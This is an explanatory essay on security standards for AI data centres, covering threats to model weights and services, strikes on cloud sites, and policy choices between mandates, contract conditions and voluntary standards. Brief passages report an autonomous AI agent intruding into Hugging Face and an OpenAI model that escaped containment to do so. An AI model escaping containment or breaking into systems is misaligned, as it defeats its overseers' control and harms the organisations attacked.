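# Cybersecurity standards for AI data centres and whether national AI plans should mandate them

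## AI data centres and what attackers want from them

An AI data centre is a facility used mainly to train or run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. These data centres also hold customers' data and run services that hospitals, banks and government offices increasingly depend on. Governments have therefore begun to ask how well the sites keep intruders out, and whether the law should require their operators to meet a security standard. As of mid-2026, nobody had finished writing such a standard for AI data centres, so the debate covers both what it should contain and who should have to follow it.

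### What is inside

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones.

The computing zone holds the accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's Tensor Processing Units that do the arithmetic of AI at great speed. Very fast memory beside each chip holds the weights while the model runs. Encrypting the weights on disk does not protect them at this stage, because they have to be loaded onto the chips in usable form. One answer is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated during processing so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

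Fast networks connect the accelerators within and across racks so that tens of thousands of them work as a single computer. At that scale, Guo and Tomlinson write, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Developers therefore save frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. These are kept in the data storage zone with the training data, so there is rarely just one set of weights to guard.

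Outside users connect through the access zone, which checks their identity, passes their requests to the right servers and moves data in and out of the building. Administrators work from the management zone, where they schedule jobs, configure machines and watch the logs for trouble. From there they can also reach the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on each server's main board. It can restart the server or replace its firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware) whatever the operating system is doing. An intruder who takes control of it operates below the level where most of the usual defences run, and malicious firmware can survive even if all the software above it is reinstalled.

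Attackers can also target operational technology (OT), the computers that control power, cooling and doors. The chips depend on these systems, so an attacker who can switch off the cooling can disrupt them without breaking into a server. Guo and Tomlinson leave OT to a parallel project, together with the site perimeter, the supply chain and the staff, so their draft covers only part of what a full standard would need. A standard limited to individual buildings would also miss the connections between them. Microsoft links distant data centres by dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together, and attackers could intercept the traffic between sites.

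### Who controls what

Several firms may share one AI data centre. One owns the building and perhaps the power and cooling plant. Another, the operator, runs the data centre and its machines. The developer trains the model and owns the weights. Customers send in their own data, either to use the developer's model or to run their own software on rented chips. Google fills most of these roles when it trains its models on its own chips in its own buildings, but many developers rent.

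When a developer rents servers, it still owns the model weights, but the operator's staff can open the machines, update their firmware or read their logs. Guo and Tomlinson call the result a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Customers want their data kept private from everyone else on the system, developers want their weights safe from theft and sabotage, and operators worry that a customer might bring in malicious code. Sharing hardware adds to the risk, because operators sometimes split a single accelerator among several customers. If the system does not clear the chip's memory properly between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the last one.

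Companies usually divide security work by contract. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises companies planning data centres to allocate security obligations this way, and to find out who designed, programmed and services the power, cooling and control equipment. This is sensible, but a contract binds only the firms that sign it, and often none of them knows every firm in the supply chain.

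Two breaches at Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, show how long a chain of AI suppliers can be. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the second, on 23 October 2026, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider, ran their own workload, and accessed datasets and other AI-related data. Notion, a workplace-software company that used Fireworks to run models inside its product, then had to tell some of its own customers that the breaches had affected them. Notion's customers had no contract with the cloud provider and probably did not know it existed.

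### Four aims

**Stealing weights or data.** Weights attract thieves because they are much cheaper to copy than to make. In some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, according to 2024 research from RAND, a US research organisation, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). The developer loses its investment, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft by a rival state could also erase years of technological advantage. The same paper describes a danger to the public: many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests are in the weights, so someone with a copy can try to remove them.

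Some developers publish their weights, so those weights don't need to be kept secret. A rival can also imitate a closed model without touching its weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a smaller model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Locks and encryption do little against this, because each request may look legitimate. Data theft harms the customers who supplied the data and the people it describes. Insiders are a threat to both weights and data, and Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents among them, since agents act on their own inside the system with real permissions.

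An attacker might tamper with a model by corrupting its training data, altering its weights or planting something in the software underneath. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a free toolkit that much of the industry uses to build models. Researchers have also shown that disturbing a graphics processor's memory can badly damage a model's accuracy. Tampering harms people who rely on the model's answers, and they may have no way of knowing it has happened. The operator cannot assume that wrong results mean an attack, because defective chips sometimes make arithmetic errors without signalling a fault.

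Attackers who want to stop the service can flood a model with requests that need a great deal of computation, or attack the power and cooling systems. As a warning, WilmerHale's lawyers cite an October 2026 incident in which attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the stores had to throw food away. They also note warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are establishing themselves in critical-infrastructure networks now so that they can disrupt them in a later crisis.

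How far the harm would spread is less certain. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose work appears in Johnson's (2026) *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, argue that so many services now depend on a handful of models that one attack could disrupt several sectors at once. This is a forecast from a group campaigning for more federal oversight, though the concentration it describes does exist.

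Some attackers want to use the chips without permission, because computing power is expensive and can be resold. Greig reports that Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant investigated cases in 2026 in which criminals hijacked companies' access to AI models and ran up more than $100,000 of charges in a single day, in some cases reaching $1 million before anyone cut them off. In such cases, the account holder gets the bill. When the unauthorised user is a foreign government or a company acting for one, the access can undermine US export rules. Those rules are meant to keep advanced chips from certain users, but a remote login can provide much of what a smuggled chip would.

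A measure that protects against one of these aims may do nothing against another. Confidential computing, for example, helps keep model weights secret but does not prevent a cooling outage. A standard can either address some of the four aims or cover all of them at a higher cost.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Of the four aims, stopping the service has the most dramatic public record, and the attackers used drones. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones that can take over from one another. On 1 March 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes, AWS customers began to lose service in the United Arab Emirates. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a data centre, causing sparks and fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*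 reported that around 60 services were down.

Late the next day, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that another had come down near a third site, in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and the power supply, and that water from fire crews or sprinklers damaged equipment. The disrupted services listed in *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (The National, 2026) include rented servers, file storage and databases, so these were general cloud sites, not facilities built mainly for AI.

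Amazon confirmed a second disruption in Bahrain from drone activity in late March. On 1 April an Iranian strike started a fire at the premises of a company there, which Bahrain's interior ministry did not name. The link to AWS rests on one unnamed source quoted by the Financial Times, which *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites. Damage to a second availability zone that month took the whole AWS region offline. In the summer Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). AWS had not confirmed this on its public status page when w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* appeared.

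On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover any data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain, UAE*). Damage across several zones in Bahrain had exceeded what the system's redundancy could absorb. The zones of an AWS region all lie within 100 kilometres of one another, so storing data in several of them protects it well against a fire or flood but poorly against a war.

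No cybersecurity standard would have stopped a drone, and guards, fences and cameras are there to keep out intruders, as Chan observes. Most customers had moved elsewhere by September, many by restoring backups. According to AWS's announcement, the data permanently lost had no copy outside the damaged sites. A rule requiring distant backups would therefore have helped more in Bahrain than any rule about passwords.

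*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. That motive has little to do with AI as such, but the Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026 were more closely related to it. The first, on 8 October, hit a site in the Ryazan region belonging to the technology group Yandex. Within a week there were two more attacks on Yandex, and then one on Russia's largest data centre, which belongs to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Neither firm has disclosed whether the machines were damaged. Sanctions would make the chips slow and expensive to replace, so the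 effects of any damage could outlast the repairs to the buildings.

### The record of weight theft

Security researchers worry most about the theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts contributed to, found no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

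Nothing disclosed since then clearly changes the first finding. The intruders at Fireworks took datasets and "other AI-related data", a vague phrase that could cover a lot, but the company did not mention weights. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, disclosed an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. According to the company's account, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but there was again no report of stolen weights.

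The absence of publicly known weight thefts is some evidence against frequent, clumsy theft, but almost no evidence about careful theft by a state, which the strictest proposals are meant to address. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A victim who does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about an earlier intrusion that did not involve weights. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would be very unlikely to announce it.

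### Plans, standards, mandates and conditions

A standard is a published specification that lists controls in enough detail for an auditor to check whether a company has them. A control is a single security measure, such as requiring two people to approve any access to model weights. Whoever writes a standard must also decide how strong an attacker the controls should stop. For AI, many people now express that choice using five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024, ranging from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

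A standard does not bind anyone by itself, and a national AI plan, which is a government's published strategy for AI, usually doesn't either. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft is part of the response. The plan could direct NIST to act because NIST is a government agency, but it cannot compel private operators. Under the draft's terms, its use is voluntary for companies outside government.

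A government can legally bind a company to security requirements through a mandate or a condition. A mandate is a legal duty to meet a requirement, with a penalty for failing to. A legislature can create one by passing a law, or a regulator can write a rule under a power it already has. A condition applies only to firms that want something from the government, such as a contract, a lease on public land or an export licence. Conditions are usually quicker to bring in, because the government can often write them into deals it is already making, but they don't bind operators that want nothing from the government.

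People who want a national AI plan to "mandate" security are therefore asking it to commit the government to one of these instruments, and the choice among them matters a great deal. US law already applies to data centres through reviews of foreign investment, Justice Department rules on sensitive data, and export controls, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Those rules govern who may own a site, see certain data or obtain certain chips, but they do not set a general standard for how well the operator must defend the site.

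A decree that Vladimir Putin issued in August 2026 allows the Russian state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. This gives operators a strong reason to take security seriously, but they also need to know what counts as "poorly protected", and without a published standard, that is up to officials.

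## Three positions on mandatory security

Nearly everyone in this debate wants AI data centres to be harder to break into, but they disagree about who should decide how much protection is enough. Some want a mandate for the riskiest facilities or developers. Others would make security a condition of receiving contracts, public land, building permits or exported chips. A third group wants the government to publish standards and offer help but let firms choose their own security.

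*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes how each position might work in practice. The RAND report draws on US security rules in other industries and on 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field. It compares four governance models without endorsing any. All four apply to developers of advanced AI models, so a company that only rents out servers would probably be affected through its customers' demands.

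### A legal duty for the riskiest firms

Supporters of a mandate argue that developers have too little commercial reason to stop hostile governments from stealing and misusing their models, because much of the harm would fall on people who have never dealt with the developer. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down to secure its systems can fall behind one that doesn't. A legal duty would place the same burden on both. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), Kelly and Maksimov accept that leading developers already have good reasons to guard against rivals, criminals and disloyal staff, "but that protection stops at the firm's perimeter".

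Some members of Congress cite recent events to argue for federal standards. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that had escaped containment broke into Hugging Face. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who called the incident a preview of the catastrophic risk of AI without "coherent federal standards". A model's escape is a different failure from a theft by outsiders, but some controls, such as tight limits on outgoing traffic, help against both.

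Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have put forward two proposals. The first, the Great American AI Act of 2026, is a broad discussion draft that also covers AI literacy and workforce training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). They introduced the second, the FRONTIER AI Act, in July. The discussion draft applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that these companies would have to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and their decisions to release models.

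In Roll Call's account, the developer would have to set out in its framework how it secures any model weights it has not made public. The developer would write the framework itself, and auditors licensed by CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, would judge whether it was good enough and check the developer twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER AI Act, adds that developers would have to report unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

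The British government moved towards a mandate after looking at data centres in general. ITPro's *UK data centers to be classed as critical infrastructure* reports that a voluntary review found "generally high" security and resilience, but also some inconsistencies. Ministers concluded that existing rules did not go far enough and consulted on whether a national regulator should oversee security standards. The inconsistencies matter because attackers can choose the weakest site, and a high average does not protect that site's customers.

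Opponents reply that a government can't sensibly mandate a standard that nobody has finished writing. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest a way round this. A law can state a principle, for example that advanced AI systems should be safe and secure, or lay down a rule, such as a particular test that every developer must run. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues would begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and add rules as good practice becomes clearer.

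Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice. These include that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that developers are still best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The last assumption is doubtful for security against states. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and such a regulator might struggle to tell whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service. They accept that heavier use of rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

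### How RAND's mandate would run

RAND's first model, government-enforced standards, combines rules and principles. Congress would pass a law turning CAISI into a regulator inside the Commerce Department, under a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The regulator would specify a baseline of controls, roughly at SL3 on RAND's five-level ladder, and tell developers exactly how to implement them. For the hardest problems, it would set only the required outcome, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering model weights, and let each developer decide how to achieve it. These outcomes correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4, so even RAND's strictest model would not require SL5.

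The board would sort developers into tiers by the number of arithmetic operations they used to train a model. In RAND's example, developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against state attackers. Those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would follow the baseline controls and undergo yearly audits. Developers below that range would register their models and certify their own compliance with the baseline. The operation count is an easily measured stand-in for how dangerous a model might be. However, a developer that learned to train an equally capable model with fewer operations could move into a tier with weaker requirements.

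Government inspectors would visit sites, interview security staff and executives, and compare each developer's written security plan with what its staff do. Teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would attack the systems to test them. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and submit a risk report every quarter. Employees could report violations to the regulator in confidence, with legal protection against retaliation.

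A developer that failed an inspection would first get time to fix the problem, for example 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines would start at $100,000 for something like missing paperwork. For systemic failures or wilful negligence, they would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continued. The regulator could also halt training or deployment and publish the developer's name.

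Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the cap would be $10 million, the same as the intended minimum fine for the worst failures. The power to stop a training run would probably deter such a company more than the fines would.

### Designation as critical infrastructure

Several groups want the US government to designate AI or data centres as critical infrastructure, as it currently does for 16 sectors. Designation would put a federal agency in charge of coordinating the sector's protection and give companies access to government help. In the version that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, companies would also come under federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. Designation would not itself require companies to meet a security standard.

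Kelly and Maksimov apply a test that CISA has proposed for new sectors. It has three criteria: the candidate is a coherent group of assets whose disruption would be debilitating, existing rules do not manage its risks adequately, and coordination would bring real benefits. In 2024 the White House declined to add space systems because other sectors already included much of them, and declined to add the bioeconomy because its risks were not distinctive enough. Kelly and Maksimov argue that neither reason applies to AI, because no existing regulator covers its risks adequately and threats such as the theft of model weights have no parallel elsewhere.

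They want CISA to lead. Maksimov told Johnson that the agency already manages eight other sectors and is used to problems that cross departments. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that designation would give access to services, often free, such as incident response, security software and real-time threat warnings. Hayden expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within an existing sector, but he also predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads. That could delay the coordination that designation is meant to provide.

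Americans for Responsible Innovation separately recommends that Congress have CISA set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and work with companies on "enforceable security standards". This goes beyond designation and would take the government much closer to a mandate. It also fits the group's view that the country should not rely solely on voluntary corporate measures, as Justice summarises it in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*.

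Others would define the sector differently. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, testified on the question before a cybersecurity panel of the House Homeland Security Committee on 29 April 2026. He suggested one sector for data centres and cloud providers because the same companies often own both, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 per cent of the market, so this sector would consist largely of three companies. MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* quotes Montgomery's warning that without proper security, adversaries will "steal, corrupt, and disrupt" data and communications on which the economy depends.

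Some people who want fewer rules, or at least fewer overlapping ones, also support designation. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres, working with the industry and leading the response to an attack. It also describes a web of state and sector-specific rules, and calls for a single streamlined framework that would update security and make data centres easier to build.

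### Security as part of a bargain

People who favour conditions think firms would accept strict security if they got something valuable in return. Arnab Datta and Tim Fist describe such a deal in *Special Compute Zones*, published by the Institute for Progress. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits, including on federal land. In exchange, AI and computing firms would commit to investing in security and keeping important technology away from US adversaries.

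rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* sets the minimum size of a cluster at 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It also gives the commercial argument. Today a developer that pays for state-grade security puts itself at a disadvantage, but under this deal the same spending would become "a sensible commercial decision". The Institute for Progress (2025) made the same proposal to the US government when it was preparing its AI Action Plan.

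Data centre operators might accept security terms they would otherwise fight if the government could save them years of waiting. Datta argues in *Compute in America* that slow permitting is the main obstacle to large clusters, and gives the example of the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which took a decade to approve. The industry's own estimates support him. The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, says in *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) that a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while power infrastructure takes three to five years and transmission lines take seven to ten. The coalition asked for faster permits and 99-year leases on federal land.

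Conditions work best when contracts and licences can refer to a standard, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends writing one in phases. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for the paper. The standard would begin with a baseline of current best practice and add levels until it could stop sophisticated state attackers. In the US, NIST would write it with other agencies and industry. Governments could then require their suppliers and firms that receive exported chips to meet it.

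Power shortages and slow permits will push many new data centres outside the West, where Grunewald and Brass Gershovich expect them to be especially vulnerable. A domestic mandate would do little to protect those sites, but a security condition on chip exports can apply wherever the chips go. A standard would also be useful even if it were voluntary, since companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are.

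The other three IAPS recommendations are about filling gaps that a standard alone would leave:

- Governments should fund research into neglected defences, including ways to stop stolen weights from leaving the building. In the US, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would hire two programme managers for this work.
- AI companies and governments should share information about incidents and near misses. US regulators could cover AI data centres under the coming federal reporting rule, set up a voluntary scheme, or require reports from federal suppliers.
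- Governments should find out which components come from China and move those supply chains to more trusted places. The US could press for this through export licences or Validated End User authorisations, which give a vetted foreign buyer standing permission to receive controlled chips.

Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, also recommends a comprehensive framework of security requirements specific to AI data centres. The think tank New America published the report, but the views are Lee's own. Lee observes that governments have mostly treated these sites as ordinary data centres, even though an attacker who gets into one may be able to extract the model itself. Such requirements could be written into a mandate, a contract or a voluntary standard.

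RAND's second model, authorisation for federal use, shows how a security condition on federal contracts would work. The White House budget office would extend its existing software-security policy to AI developers, and a new contract clause would require AI systems to have an authorisation. Congress would not need to pass a law. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, would run the scheme. When Mitch and colleagues wrote, a developer could offer its models to agencies through an approved cloud service without applying the full set of controls to the systems where it built them. The new authorisation would require the controls on those systems too.

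A private assessor accredited by FedRAMP would carry out inspections. The developer would choose the assessor, which gives assessors some reason to go easy on their clients. Requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the work. Models that handle personnel records would need SL1 to SL3, with requirements rising to SL5 for models that analyse secret intelligence. An authorisation might last two years. A developer that failed to fix a fault could lose its authorisation, and officials could warn other agencies that use its models. The penalty is lost business, so it would have little effect on a company that sells almost nothing to the government.

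A developer that also builds on private land and generates its own power might escape conditions altogether. Conditions also can't be too strict, because developers may give up federal work and leave agencies without the best models. An authorisation that expires every two years lets the government check compliance repeatedly, while a building permit gives it most of its leverage before the site opens.

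### Voluntary standards with government help

The first argument for letting firms choose their own security measures is that good security is in their interest. A developer whose weights leak loses a very valuable asset and some of its reputation. The leading companies also have money and skilled staff, and several have promised in published frameworks to strengthen security as their models become more capable. Mitch and colleagues present both this argument and its main rival, and they take the risks of regulation seriously. Officials may lack the expertise to write good requirements or keep them up to date. Companies that don't feel committed to the rules may do only what they need to pass an audit. Strict requirements could also keep small firms out of the market and slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no similar burden.

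The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, leans against mandates. Its *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) praises the plan for treating cybersecurity as "not a mere compliance exercise" and calls for "flexible, risk-based solutions". It describes government as a facilitator of open models and supports letting developers decide how open their models should be. But it also welcomes the plan's proposal to keep hardware and software from foreign adversaries out of AI infrastructure, a ban that operators would have to follow.

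The Trump administration held a version of this position in July 2025, when its plan played down regulation and proposed a new centre through which companies could share information about threats to AI. Industry witnesses at the April 2026 hearing also talked about coordination, in forms that would not oblige operators to install anything. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association, said data centres would benefit from having their own coordinating council. Scott Algeier, who runs the IT industry's threat-sharing organisation, said it had already created a special interest group for data-centre providers, CyberScoop reports.

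RAND describes two ways to organise this position. One is an industry certification model, in which developers would set up a consortium, write the standards together and accredit outside auditors. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules. A public registry would list certified models, and a member that didn't fix its faults could lose its certificate and have the reasons published.

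An industry-run standard has the advantage that the people writing it would know which controls work and which are expensive but do little for security. It would be hard to enforce, however. Industry-run schemes in other sectors have relied on powers that come from government, and an AI consortium would have none. It would depend on members being willing to embarrass one another, and fear of embarrassment might keep the least secure companies from joining.

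RAND's fourth model keeps self-regulation and adds government help in particular areas. NIST would write technical standards with industry. Intelligence agencies would pass on warnings, and developers would report what they saw on their own networks. Official red teams, hackers who play the attacker, would test developers' defences for free. There would be no regular inspections and no penalties.

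Official red teams could offer things private testers usually can't. Some use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of particular foreign services, and one CISA team spent eight months assessing a single federal agency, while private tests typically take two or three. But Mitch and colleagues report chronic staff shortages, and CISA's red team shrank after government efficiency reviews in early 2025. Developers might also hesitate to let the government find weaknesses that could become an argument for regulating them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders can watch the attack as it happens.

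Congress could support the voluntary approach too. Cybersecurity Dive describes provisions in a federal bill that would create testbeds for AI security and renew legal protection for companies that share threat information. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office audit how well developers protect their model weights. The audit would be useful to supporters of any position, because much of the argument depends on how good current security is.

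### How the four models compare

Mitch and colleagues rate each model on the security it would achieve, how likely firms are to comply, and how well it limits the burden on industry. A "low" rating in the last column means a heavy burden.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps burden down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
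| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, informed by interviews and experience in other industries, and nobody has tried any of the four models on AI developers. The ratings also depend heavily on how many firms each model would reach. Mitch and colleagues give authorisation for federal use a lower security rating than the mandate because developers can opt out, even though its top tier aims for SL5 and the mandate's requirements stop at around SL4. A government that mainly wanted extreme protection for a few sites doing secret work might therefore do better with contracts than with RAND's version of a mandate.

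The summary seems to rate industry certification too favourably on burden. It gives certification the same "high" score as self-regulation, which imposes no burden, but the fuller comparison describes certification's burden as moderate. Members would still have to pay for audits and fix any problems the auditors found.

Mitch and colleagues say that the choice should depend mainly on the purpose of the scheme, how dangerous policymakers think AI could become, and how far they trust market incentives. Someone who expects catastrophic harm has a stronger reason to accept a heavy burden on a few companies than someone who expects milder harm. The comparison helps people with settled views on those questions choose a model, but it doesn't establish whether their views are right.

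### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Even when strict security works, it could give a few companies and the officials who oversee them power that outsiders can't easily check. This could happen if only those companies can afford the security and only vetted employees may see how the strongest models work. A company could then cite security to turn away independent researchers or hide an embarrassing failure. These problems could arise under any of the three positions, but a mandate would spread them furthest.

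Parts of the RAND report support the objection. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict standards may favour rich companies and shut out smaller ones. They also discuss giving security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, which would require them to be US citizens. AI research relies heavily on people born abroad, so this rule could reduce the number of people who understand these systems from working on them. More of them would also depend on a government clearance, which might make some slower to criticise their employer or the state.

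Supporters of strict security can reply that a company can keep its weights secret and still be open about how it behaves. An outside evaluator can test a model for dangerous abilities without taking a copy, and a developer can publish its safety policy without revealing the layout of its network. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules for advanced AI, finds that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting weights. They also commonly require developers to publish their safety protocols, often in redacted form, and most protect whistleblowers. The security questions in the Obernolte–Trahan proposal concern weights that are not public, so the proposal need not stop anyone from publishing a model openly.

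Weak security is also a poor way to spread power, because a stolen model is likely to end up with a foreign government or a criminal group, and neither will invite public scrutiny. This seems to me the stronger part of the reply, but it does not solve the problem.

The scheme itself has to require openness, and under RAND's mandate much of the information disclosed would stay inside government. Whistleblowers would report to the regulator, and the annual report on the industry's security would not name any developer, although the regulator could name those that failed to comply in a separate yearly list. For anyone worried about concentrated power, the important details are therefore who may test the models, who decides what to redact, and whether those people answer to anyone besides the company and the regulator.

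### Where the positions part

The three camps disagree partly about values, such as how far to trust companies or the state, but much of their disagreement is about four practical questions.

One disagreement is whether companies underinvest in security. IAPS argues that they probably do, because a company that suffers a breach doesn't bear the harm to national security and other firms. Supporters of voluntary standards point to how much a developer has to lose. Both could be right, because the value of the model weights may justify strong protection against criminals but not the much stronger protection needed to stop a state.

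The three positions also differ on how complete a standard must be before it becomes mandatory. Schuett and colleagues would mandate a principle now and fill in the detail later. A government that sets security conditions can negotiate them for one site or contract without waiting for a general standard. Supporters of voluntary standards have more reason to wait, because a premature rule could lock in controls that turn out to be useless.

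The three positions also differ over cost. Strict requirements could slow developers down, which counts against a mandate. But IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. If the savings are large, waiting for a better standard would also be expensive, because operators are building data centres at record speed and more of them would need retrofitting.

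Supporters of mandates can cite precedents in nuclear power, electricity and health care, where the US government already requires security measures. Sceptics can reply that, under past regulation, some companies learned to satisfy inspectors without becoming much harder to attack.

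## Whether operators underinvest without rules

A company underinvests in security when it stops spending even though another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting everyone's losses as well as its own. A company that invests enough can still be easy to break into, because perfect protection would cost more than it is worth. IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Economists have several reasons to expect AI companies to underinvest, and the remedies differ.

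### Harm that falls on others

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Spending lowers the probability that an attack will succeed, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

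An example with invented numbers shows what happens when some of the loss falls on other people. Suppose a thief is certain to try to steal a developer's weights and has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if the developer adds nothing to its existing security. If the developer spends another z million dollars, the probability falls to 0.5/(z + 1). A theft would cost the developer $200 million, so its spending and expected loss together, in millions of dollars, come to

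z + 200 × 0.5/(z + 1) = z + 100/(z + 1).

Each extra $1 million of spending adds 1 to this total and subtracts about 100/(z + 1)². The total is lowest where the two amounts are equal, so (z + 1)² = 100 and z = 9. The developer spends $9 million and accepts a risk of 0.5/10, or 5 per cent.

Suppose the theft would also cost other people $1,600 million, for example because criminals use the stolen model to attack them. The total loss is then $1,800 million, and the same steps give (z + 1)² = 900 and z = 29. The best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is $29 million, which leaves a risk of 1.7 per cent. The extra $20 million would reduce other people's expected losses by about $53 million but the developer's own by only about $7 million, so the developer has no financial reason to spend it.

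A company that only runs the data centre may have even less at stake. If a theft would cost it only a $50 million contract, it does best to spend $4 million on security.

| Losses counted | Amount | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's only | $50 million | $4 million | 10% |
| The developer's only | $200 million | $9 million | 5% |
| Everyone's | $1,800 million | $29 million | 1.7% |

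The developer can close the first of these gaps by negotiating a contract that makes the operator pay it damages after a theft. The larger gap remains because the developer has no reason to negotiate damages for third parties.

### What the example depends on

The gap comes mainly from the assumed $1,600 million loss to outsiders, and nobody knows the true figure. If outsiders stood to lose only $42 million, the best spending for everyone would be $10 million, which is $1 million more than the developer would choose. The example also assumes an attack is certain. With a one-in-four chance of an attack and the original $1,600 million loss, the developer would spend $4 million and the best spending for everyone would be $14 million.

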